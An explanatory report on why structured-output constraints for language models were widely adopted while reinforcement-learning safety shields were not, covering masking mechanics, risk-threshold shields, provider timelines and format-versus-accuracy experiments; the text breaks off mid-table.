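# Why structured-output constraints were widely adopted while symbolic safety layers were not

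## How schema constraints and safety shields work

Software that calls a language model usually needs the answer in a fixed form, such as a record with one field for a date and another for a price, because another program will read it. Since 2024 the main AI providers have sold a feature called structured outputs, which stops the model from producing text that breaks the form. In 2017 researchers published a similar device for a different purpose. Their "shield" blocks dangerous actions by a learned system, meaning a system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or reward and not from hand-written rules. A shield is one kind of symbolic safety layer, a set of explicit rules, enforced outside the learned system, that block or replace its outputs or actions to prevent harm. Structured outputs became a standard product feature, but shields did not, even though the two devices work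 in nearly the same way. Two shield developers, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the technique has "seen limited application".

### From a schema to a mask

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

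$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the score of token $v$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which this loop, called decoding, ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token.

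Nothing in the generation loop guarantees that an answer has the required format. Most structured answers use JSON, a text format in which curly braces enclose named fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) points out that an unconstrained model can pick a curly brace even where it makes the JSON invalid. Developers used to cope by rewording their instructions and retrying failed requests. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by setting the probability of every token that would break a given grammar or schema to zero at each step.

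The developer states the output's form in JSON Schema, a standard notation for which fields, types and values data may contain. The schema can also limit, for example, the length of a list or the pattern a string must match. The procedure from there is much the same everywhere. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describe almost identical loops.

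1. Before decoding starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates the texts the schema permits.
2. At each step it works out which tokens may come next. A token qualifies if, once it joins the text, at least one valid way to finish remains.
3. The software builds a mask, which holds 0 for each qualifying token and minus infinity for every other token, and adds it to the scores.
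4. Softmax runs on the masked scores. The excluded tokens get probability zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to one ("renormalising").
5. The software draws a token, appends it, updates its position in the grammar and goes back to step 2. The end-of-sequence token qualifies only when the text is already complete.

If $A$ is the set of qualifying tokens, steps 3 and 4 amount to a single formula, which Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write as

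$$q(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[v \in A]$ equals 1 if $v$ qualifies and 0 if it does not. For a qualifying token, the expression reduces to $p(v)/p(A)$, the model's probability for that token divided by the total probability of all qualifying tokens. A qualifying token that was twice as probable as another before the constraint is therefore still twice as probable after it.

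The test in step 2 checks whether the text can still be completed, because a text can be free of errors so far and still have no valid completion. The mask must exclude the token that makes completion impossible, even if the error would only show at a later token. Every drawn token then leaves the text completable, and the end token is available only when the text is complete, so any text that ends is valid.

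A schema constraint does not guarantee a complete record. OpenAI warns that an answer that hits a length limit may stop in the middle of a record. The model can also refuse an unsafe request, in which case it returns no record. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that prompting and fine-tuning shift probabilities, whereas a mask removes options, so its guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers or whether the content is right.

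### A schema with one field

OpenAI's own example uses a very small schema. The answer must be an object with exactly one field, `value`, which must hold a number. The text `{"value": 8}` fits. Suppose a user asks how many legs a spider has, and the vocabulary contains only a handful of tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Candidate token | Model's probability | Qualifies? | After the mask |
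|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `The` | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| | `{"` | 0.24 | yes | 0.67 |
| | `Eight` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| | `{` | 0.12 | yes | 0.33 |
| | `[` | 0.04 | no | 0 |
| `{"val` | `ue` | 0.70 | yes | 1 |
| | `uation` | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| | `{` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| `{"value": ` | `8` | 0.60 | yes | 0.86 |
| | `"` | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| | `6` | 0.10 | yes | 0.14 |
| | `null` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

Without the constraint, the model would have begun with prose 60% of the time at the first step. The two allowed tokens have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.12, which sum to 0.36. Dividing each by 0.36 gives 0.67 and 0.33.

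At the second step only one token survives. Software can exploit this, since there is no need to run a large model to find out which of one options it prefers. Geng and colleagues timed an open-source library called Guidance, which skips ahead in such places, on a collection of medium-sized schemas from the code-hosting site GitHub. It took a median of 7.6 milliseconds per token, against 16.7 for the same model with no constraint. (Two other libraries in the same test were slower than the unconstrained model, so the saving depends on the engineering.)

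The third step shows that the method does not rule out wrong values of the right type. The quotation mark is removed because it would begin a string such as "eight", and the schema requires a number. But `6` is also a number, so it stays, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.14. OpenAI tells developers that structured outputs do not prevent mistakes inside the values.

Renormalising one step at a time can also change how often a model gives each valid answer, compared with running it unmasked and discarding the invalid answers. Alpay and Senturk show this with a grammar that permits only two texts, `a` and `ba`. Their model begins with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. After `a` it stops with probability 0.1, and after `b` it continues to `a` with probability 0.01. Without the mask, it produces the complete text `a` in 6% of runs and `ba` in 0.4%, so `ba` makes up about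 one in sixteen of its valid answers. With the mask, the model still begins with `b` 40% of the time, because the grammar allows both letters at the start, but the mask then forces it to complete `ba`, which therefore makes up 40% of its answers.

### Grammars and finite-state machines

Step 2 requires tracking the position in the grammar, and there are two common ways to do this. The simpler is a finite-state machine, which consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and incoming character, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end.

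Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a pattern for decimal numbers that consists of some digits, an optional point and more digits. After the token `1`, a finite-state machine for this pattern allows another `1`, a point or `.2`. Once a point has appeared, the machine moves to a state with no transition for a second point, so the tokens `.` and `.2` are masked. Because the states are few and known in advance, software can go through the vocabulary once, record which tokens each state accepts, and look them up during generation. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes the decoding loop as masking every token without an outgoing edge from the current state, drawing one of the remaining tokens, and following its edge.

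A finite-state machine cannot count without limit. OpenAI's example is a schema for user interfaces in which each component holds a list of child components with the same structure. To close the right number of brackets, the software must track how many are open, and that number has no upper bound. A context-free grammar can express such nesting. The corresponding machine adds an entry to a stack when a bracket opens and removes it when the bracket closes. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason, though it concedes that the choice makes no practical difference for a schema as simple as `value`.

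Either way, a model's tokens do not line up with the symbols of the grammar, a mismatch that *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies as the main source of complexity in the field. The token `{"` covers a brace and the start of a string, while `val` is a fragment of a field name. The software therefore has to test each token from every position the grammar might be in.

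OpenAI reported that this preparation took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. It happens only the first time a schema is used, because the provider keeps the result for later requests. How a grammar is written also affects the amount of computation. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always yield the same masks, even when one requires far more computation per token.

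### Agents, environments and safety specifications

Shields come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment then changes and returns a reward. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its policy, a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ for how likely it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, to collect as much reward as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that delivers packages between buildings in a shifting wind.

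The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ (which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), and a reward function. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

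An agent can earn high reward without being safe. While exploring, it has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and it learns from a penalty for accidents only after some have happened. Könighofer and colleagues add that a penalty does not guarantee that the agent will be safe once trained, either.

Shielding therefore starts from a separate document, the safety specification, which states formally what must never happen. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write theirs in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G(\mathit{level} > 0)$, for instance, means that the level of a water tank stays above zero at every moment. What makes a specification a *safety* specification is that every violation happens at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair it. "The drone never hits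 a building" qualifies. "The drone eventually arrives" does not, because however late it is, it may still turn up. (The dead-end test for text has the same shape: a beginning that no continuation can save.)

The shield also needs an environment model, a simplified formal description of how the world responds to actions. The model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. In the drone example, Könighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and the destination.

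The 2017 shield treats the environment as an opponent in a game. Software marks the unsafe states, then works backwards, marking every state from which the opponent could force the agent into a marked one. When there are no more states to mark, the unmarked states are safe. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a safe state and blocks the rest.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a tank that holds 100 litres. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second and out at up to 1, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. This limit follows from the overflow and valve rules combined with the model of the flow, and is not itself written in the specification.

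### Risk, pre-shields and post-shields

For many tasks this worst-case view forbids too much. A drone cannot exclude every conceivable gust, so later shields put a number on the danger and compare it with a limit. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as it can. Over a horizon of $h$ steps,

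$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m_{h-1}(s')$$

where $m_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest accident probability that any policy could achieve from $s'$ in the remaining $h-1$ steps. It is 1 if $s'$ is itself unsafe. Software computes these values backwards, beginning with zero steps left.

Given a threshold $\delta$, there are two places to put the shield. A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses, and hands it a restricted list:

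$$\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}(s) = \{\, a : \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \delta \,\}$$

If no action passes, the pre-shield falls back to the least risky ones. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and steps in afterwards:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user supplies the function $f$, which determines the replacement action. It might always return braking, or it might return the safest action or the safe action that the agent rated highest.

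The delivery drone is at the entrance to a narrow alley and can fly through it, take a detour or hover. This example uses a threshold of 5% and invented numbers.

- *Alley.* The wind blows the drone into a wall at once with probability 0.04. Otherwise the drone is in the alley, where even the safest flight onward has a 5% chance of a crash. The risk is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088.
- *Detour.* The immediate crash probability is 0.01, and the rest of the route carries 2%. The risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.030.
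- *Hover.* With probability 0.1 the drone drifts into the alley (5% from there), and with probability 0.9 it stays where it is (2% from there). The risk is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.023.

The alley fails, though its immediate danger of 4% is below the limit. As with the tank, the decision depends on what comes next. Now suppose the trained policy likes the alley because it is short:

| Action | Risk | Policy's probability | With a pre-shield | With a post-shield that substitutes hovering |
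|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | 8.8% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 3.0% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Hover | 2.3% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The pre-shield keeps the policy's two-to-one preference for the detour over hovering. The post-shield moves the entire 0.70 to the action $f$ returns, which here is hovering, so the drone hovers most of the time. If $f$ instead returned the agent's preferred safe action, the detour would get 0.90. Post-shields have the practical advantage of working with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield needs one that accepts a list of permitted actions. If the threshold were 1%, all three actions would fail and the pre-shield would leave only hovering.

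A shield that checks each action separately can let the total risk exceed the limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps, each time choosing between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The limit on the chance of disaster over all four steps is also 10%. The shield allows the dangerous action at the first step because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on, and it allows it at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the dangerous action every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

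Researchers have tried other rules for the cut-off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) judges each action relative to the safest one in the same state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed limit but, if no action meets it, permits any action close enough to the safest. However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can both keep the overall limit and be maximally permissive.

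### One operation on a set of options

At the first step, the mask leaves the qualifying tokens `{"` and `{` with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and the pre-shield gives the detour and hovering the same probabilities. Both use the same formula, though the examples were arranged to produce matching figures. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives this formula for game-playing agents. In its example, an agent has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. When the rules of the game exclude the third action, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number, softmax runs as usual, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. These are steps 3 and 4 of constrained decoding, applied to actions instead of tokens. Pranger and Könighofer's software likewise passes the pre-shield to the learning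 algorithm as a Boolean action mask, a list with one yes-or-no entry for each action.

A schema mask is a pre-shield for text generation, which is itself a Markov decision process. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) defines the state as the text so far, an action as the choice of a token, and the transition as deterministically appending that token to the text. If a text counts as unsafe when no valid completion exists, a token that leaves a valid completion has risk 0, because an agent playing safe can always reach that completion, and any other token has risk 1. For any threshold below 1, the pre-shield's list is then exactly the set $A$ of qualifying tokens. This equivalence is an inference from the definitions alone, and none of these works states it as a theorem.

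Some recent systems use constrained decoding to enforce safety rules. *MENTOR* (2026) protects language-model agents that call external tools. One of its components, a "token shield", masks tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names while the model generates a name. If booking a train is unsafe and booking a flight is safe, the tokens for `book_` remain available because they can still lead to a safe name. *AGDecode* (2026) also applies safety rules through the ordinary interface of constrained decoding, changing only the test that a token has to pass.

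A token mask most closely resembles the 2017 pre-shields with absolute guarantees. A post-shield is more like checking a finished answer and replacing it if it fails. A shield with a threshold above zero can permit an action that ends in an accident, which has no counterpart in a schema mask.

### What each device needs as input

A developer who wants structured outputs supplies a schema, and the provider handles everything else. Often the developer doesn't write the schema by hand, because OpenAI's programming libraries can generate it from a data type in the developer's code.

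The user of a shield supplies more. The call that builds a shield in Pranger and Könighofer's software is only a few lines long, but it refers to an environment model written in PRISM, a specialised language for probabilistic systems, and to a safety property in the same notation. The user also sets a threshold, and the published example uses 0.05 with a horizon of 15 steps. The user then writes a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model. For example, a drone's sensors report a position in metres, but the model may have only numbered grid cells, so the function converts the position to a cell. A post-shield also needs the replacement function $f$.

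| What the device must have | Structured outputs | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for what is allowed | The schema | A safety specification |
| A description of how the world responds | Nothing to supply: a chosen token joins the text | An environment model |
| A tolerated level of risk | Nothing to supply: a valid completion exists or it does not | A threshold, usually with a horizon |
| The current state | Nothing to supply: the state is the text | A translation from observations to model states |

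The blank entries follow from the correspondence above. Text generation has an environment, a risk and a state, but the environment is simple enough for the provider to build into the decoder once, for every customer and schema. A drone, a water tank and a car each need a separate model of their environment, and writing one takes considerable work.

Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera recognised the obstacle. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it. A schema mask has no such gap, because appending a token has exactly the effect that the decoder assumes. However, its guarantee covers only the form of the output, so a wrong answer such as six legs still passes.

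## What was adopted and what was not, 2017 to 2026

Constrained decoding and shielding both began as academic research, and shielding is older. Könighofer and colleagues trace it to a 2015 paper on reactive systems, such as industrial controllers, which respond continually to outside inputs. The earliest work on constrained decoding that Geng and colleagues cite dates from 2019. Lack of time therefore does not explain why shields fell behind. Schema constraints went from free tools to a product in little more than a year, while shields were still not widely used nine years after researchers brought them to reinforcement learning.

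### From open-source tools to JSON mode

In 2023, developers who wanted constrained decoding usually had to run the language model themselves. Geng and colleagues date three of the main open-source tools to that year: Guidance, Outlines (which grew out of Willard and Louf's work on finite-state machines) and the grammar module of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. All three mask tokens during decoding, which is easy with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Customers who use a closed model over the internet generally cannot intervene between tokens, so only the provider can add the mask.

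When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that two free tools, llama.cpp grammars and jsonformer, could already guarantee output that matched a schema on open-weight models. He noted that OpenAI's earlier features could not guarantee this.

There were two such features, function calling and JSON mode. Willison's notes from an OpenAI developer event later in 2024 date them to June 2023 and November 2023. With function calling, a developer describes a program's functions, and the model returns a JSON object with the arguments for one of them. OpenAI's example is a request to open a car window and turn off the air conditioning. JSON mode was for JSON outside function calls, and it covered only syntax. Asked how many legs a spider has, a model in JSON mode could answer `{"legs": "eight"}`, which is valid JSON but breaks a schema that requires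 a numeric field called `value`.

Accounts differ on whether JSON mode guaranteed even valid syntax. When OpenAI announced it, the company promised that the model would respond with valid JSON. Mazur (2023), in *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo’s JSON mode*, quotes documentation from the same week that describes the model as "constrained to only generate strings that parse into valid JSON". But Willison wrote in 2024 that neither of the earlier modes guaranteed valid JSON, although in his experience they usually produced it. By then OpenAI was also making a weaker claim, that JSON mode improved reliability. Everyone agrees that it did not enforce a schema.

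### OpenAI's test of August 2024

OpenAI released Structured Outputs as a generally available feature on 6 August 2024. It acknowledged its debt to open-source tools, naming outlines, jsonformer, instructor, guidance and lark. It also published three scores from its own test of how often a model's answers match complex JSON schemas.

| Model | Constrained decoding | Answers that matched the schema |
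|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613, an older model | no | under 40% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained on complicated schemas | no | 93% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | yes | 100% |

People often set the first number beside the last, which makes the mask look responsible for the whole improvement. In fact the newer model, with its extra training, accounts for at least 53 points, and the mask added the final seven. (OpenAI had been training its models on formats for some time. In 2023 OpenAI reported a 38% improvement on format-following tasks for an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

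When 93% of answers follow the schema, about one in fourteen breaks it. A program that makes ten such requests in a row, with independent errors, would complete all ten without a failure only 48% of the time. OpenAI judged 93% too unreliable for the applications developers wanted to build.

OpenAI measured these scores on its own benchmark, and the announcement includes neither the schemas nor their number. The mask nearly guarantees a score of 100%, so that result shows whether the software works but little about the model. Testing the older model with the mask would have been more informative because it would have separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of training. OpenAI offered the constraint for function calls on gpt-4-0613 but published no score for that combination.

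The 100% also applies only to schemas that the service accepts, and OpenAI supports only a subset of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six constrained-decoding engines on eight sets drawn from the collection. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the output complied with it. The closed engines, from OpenAI and Google, had the lowest coverage on all but one set, but when they accepted a schema, their output almost always complied. Geng and colleagues conclude that the providers deliberately implemented only the features of the standard that they could support reliably.

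Guidance had the best coverage on six of the eight sets, but Geng and colleagues distribute the benchmark through the Guidance project's own repository, so an outside replication of the ranking would be useful. The two kinds of test differ regardless of the ranking. OpenAI measured how often answers fit supported schemas, while Geng and colleagues also counted the schemas that an engine rejected.

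### Google and Anthropic

Google had started enforcing schemas a few months before OpenAI. Liu and Koo (2024), in *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*, write that Google introduced the feature, which it called controlled generation, for Gemini 1.5 Pro at its May 2024 I/O conference. A reply on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Gemini-1.5-flash does not use defined schema*, quotes documentation that also uses the name "constrained decoding".

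At the time, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted a schema only as a description in the prompt, without enforcing it. According to the reply in the same thread, this mostly worked, but the model followed complicated schemas less reliably. Google extended enforcement to Flash in September 2024. Liu and Koo add that one of the function-calling modes also turned enforcement on automatically, so some developers got it without asking.

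Anthropic followed more than a year later with a public beta in November 2025, announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. Dated updates to that announcement record the later steps.

| Provider | First schema enforcement | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2024, on Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash. November 2025: JSON Schema on all actively supported Gemini models |
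| OpenAI | 6 August 2024, for function calls on every model that supported them and for direct answers on the two newest | Generally available from the first day |
| Anthropic | 14 November 2025, as a beta on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 4 December 2025: Haiku 4.5. 4 February 2026: general release, with support for more complex schemas |

Google's first version of structured outputs used schemas in the style of OpenAPI 3.0, a standard for describing web services. In November 2025, *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for JSON Schema itself, including recursive schemas and minimum and maximum values for numbers. Developers could then define a data type once, in a common programming library, and use it with Gemini directly.

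As of October 2026, structured outputs are a routine part of Anthropic's and Google's current products. Anthropic's technical guide, *Structured outputs*, lists seventeen supported models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributes the guarantee to constrained decoding. Customers can use the feature through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, it works with the older Claude integration, which stops at Opus 4.6, but not with the newer one. Google's Gemini guide, also titled *Structured outputs*, demonstrates the feature on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

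### Shields since 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the 2015 shield to systems that learn, with practical uses in mind from the start. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has rules for staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit, while the learning algorithm handles matters such as how smooth a ride the passenger likes. They also gave two reasons to expect that the method would work in real systems. A shield does not depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm, and details left out of its model add nothing to the computation needed to produce it.

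Later research produced shields for agents that see only part of their environment, for continuous movement and for several agents at once. Könighofer and colleagues review this work and report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. Other researchers reached similar designs independently. Fulton and Platzer, for example, used a theorem prover to decide which actions a learning system was allowed to take.

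Two popular reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that this makes a pre-shield simple to attach. Reinforcement learning did adopt this kind of mask, but few practitioners had software that would compute the list of unsafe actions for their environment.

Shielding was slow to find applications. The review by Könighofer and colleagues appeared in November 2025 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, and two of its five authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. The review compares shielding to the early years of deep reinforcement learning, because researchers first tried both on computer games. It describes work on robotics and autonomous driving as having begun "only recently" and as "the first steps" towards real-world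 problems. For driving, it cites a 2022 journal article on planning for human-robot interaction. Its own demonstrations use the delivery drone, simulated on a small grid.

Seven months later, in June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer gave a more pessimistic assessment, writing that shielding had not seen many applications in reinforcement learning research either. This is more surprising than its absence from factories and roads, because a researcher with a simulated robot faces no regulator or liability and can try a shield at little risk. Pranger and Könighofer attributed the lack of use to missing software and the expertise needed to build environment models.

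The number of available tools is a rough, independent measure of adoption. In 2025 Geng and colleagues compared six constrained-decoding engines. For shields in probabilistic environments, Pranger and Könighofer know of only one tool, their own Tempest. This count leaves out some software, because shields with absolute guarantees do not need a probabilistic tool. Until 2026, Tempest users had to run it from the command line, read a table of results from a file and write their own code to connect it to the learning system.

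The new library lets users apply shielding from Python, the language in which most reinforcement learning experiments run. It includes small grid worlds, some with unpredictable movement and some with opponents, so that newcomers can experiment without writing a model first. Shielding in 2026 was roughly where schema constraints had been in 2023, available as a free library for people who run their own systems. No provider had yet built it into a product, as OpenAI had done with the ideas of Outlines and Guidance.

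### Availability and actual use

Release dates show what companies offer but not how many customers use it, and public statements about usage are vague. Liu and Koo mention "rapid adoption" within months of the first release. Google wrote in 2025 that structured outputs were among the tools developers of real applications used most often. Geng and colleagues call constrained decoding the dominant technology for enforcing structured output. None of the three gives a number of users or a share of requests. The first two statements also come from the seller, and the third compares ways of enforcing a format, so it does not show how many applications enforce one.

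The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, used Gemini to divide coverage into separate stories. In *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output*, it reports that up to half of the JSON objects were invalid with some versions of the prompt, and that a growing library of repair routines did not solve the problem. It describes the results as nearly flawless after the switch to structured outputs. This account is limited evidence because it covers one user and does not show how many others were satisfied.

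The best evidence of heavy use is indirect. Three competitors built the same feature, and Google and Anthropic kept extending it to new models and more complex schemas. Companies seldom maintain a feature across an entire product range if nobody uses it, so wide use is very likely. But this evidence doesn't show whether the feature is used in, say, a tenth of all requests or half of them. A provider's count of requests that carry a schema would settle that question, as would a representative survey of developers.

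The evidence on how widely shields were adopted consists of statements by people who build them. They know the field well and have no obvious reason to play down their own technique, although a paper that introduces an easier tool benefits from stressing how little people used the old ones. Könighofer and Pranger co-wrote both the 2025 review and the 2026 paper, so the two statements are little more than one opinion. Neither is based on a count of deployed systems.

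The two totals are also hard to compare. Any program that passes a language model's answer to another program could use a schema constraint, and there are a great many of those. A shield is useful only where a learning agent can do serious damage. Könighofer and colleagues observe that the unsafe exploration inherent in reinforcement learning has impeded its use in safety-critical systems. If few companies let such an agent control dangerous machinery, few shields will be in operation, even if every one of those companies uses one. However, shields are also neglected in simulated research, where there are plenty of candidates, which counts against this explanation for the low number of shields.

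Published research can miss safety rules inside proprietary systems. A carmaker that checks a learned driving system against fixed rules has little reason to publish them, and its engineers may not call them a "shield". Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding fits within supervisory control theory, a framework from 1987 in which a high-level controller can disable actions of the controllers below it. An engineer trained in that tradition could build something very similar without reading the 2017 paper. Explicit safety rules do operate in some aircraft and cars, and around the tool calls of some AI agents. The evidence of non-adoption therefore applies to shields in particular, not to every symbolic safety layer.

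## Capability cost as the explanation

One explanation for the difference in adoption is capability cost, the performance that a system loses on its intended task when someone adds a constraint. On this account, developers adopted schema constraints but not shields because schemas reduce performance very little and shields reduce it a great deal. Researchers have studied the two effects separately, so comparing them is an inference.

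Both halves of the argument have some support. Recent experiments trace most of the accuracy that language models lose in structured answers to the request for a format, not to the mask that enforces it. The case against shields starts from simple logic. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies an agent could follow, and $\Pi_S$ is the smaller set that a shield permits, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_S} \mathrm{reward}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{reward}(\pi)$$

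because the best member of a set can't beat the best member of a larger set that contains it. An agent that has already found the best policy can only lose reward or stay level when someone attaches a shield.

Constraints can also slow generation, and for schemas the effect depends heavily on the software. In the test by Geng and colleagues, each token took about 17 milliseconds with no constraint, less than half that with Guidance, 29 with llama.cpp and 47 with Outlines. Outlines also spent a median of eight seconds preparing each schema, while the other two libraries needed well under a tenth of a second. Developers who want speed can therefore choose a different library, and most of the debate has been about accuracy.

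### The dispute over formats and reasoning

In August 2024, the month OpenAI released Structured Outputs, Tam and colleagues posted the paper *Let Me Speak Freely?*. According to Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), they tried JSON, XML and YAML on several models and found that reasoning got significantly worse, with larger losses under stricter restrictions. The makers of Outlines answered with *Say What You Mean*, a post by Will Kurt. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed the losses on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

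Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks from this dispute on Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts. The model had to join the last letters of several names, keep track of objects that people swap, and solve school maths problems. It wrote each response as a JSON object with its reasoning in one field and its answer in the next.

| Setting | Last letters | Swapped objects | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
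| No constraint | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No library lowered the score on any task, but some of the improvement probably comes from how a library handles tokens rather than from the constraint itself. All four libraries enforce the same format, yet their scores on the swapping task differ by more than three points. Geng and colleagues suspect that Guidance benefits from repairing awkward token boundaries at the end of the prompt. The unconstrained model was also asked for JSON, so the test doesn't measure what the model loses by answering in JSON instead of prose.

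### Separating the request from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied that loss in a larger experiment, reported in *The Format Tax*. They gave six open-weight models competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each formatted request ran with and without a grammar mask, using the same prompt. A correct answer counted even if the model had broken the format.

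| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | |
| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Same prompt, with the mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by about four points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect was already present with the prompt alone in 36 of those, and appeared only with the mask in the other three.

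Some individual results show the mask doing more harm than the average suggests. On competition maths, JSON output lowered the six models' scores by a mean of 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it (averaging the per-model figures that Lee and colleagues publish). The mask therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the mean loss, too large a share to call minor. The smallest model, SmolLM3, lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it.

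Much of the loss is avoidable. When Lee and colleagues let a model answer in free text and then asked it to reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11. These results suggest that models struggle more with reasoning inside the format than with putting a finished answer into it.

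Commercial models mostly did better. With JSON and a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average than they did in free text. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano also handled JSON, but its maths score fell by 59 points when a grammar forced it to write XML. It wrote placeholders for a calculation to come instead of the answer. The older gpt-5-nano did well on the same XML task, so XML itself did not cause the drop. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training on structured outputs concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. They acknowledge that four commercial models are a small sample, but this case suggests that how much a constraint lowers performance depends on whether the provider trained the model for it.

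### How much room the model has

Fan argues that how much capability a model loses under structured output depends on how much spare capacity it has for the task. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition maths. Some prompts asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and others asked for a long JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A third type asked for the same analysis in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of long instructions.

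| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
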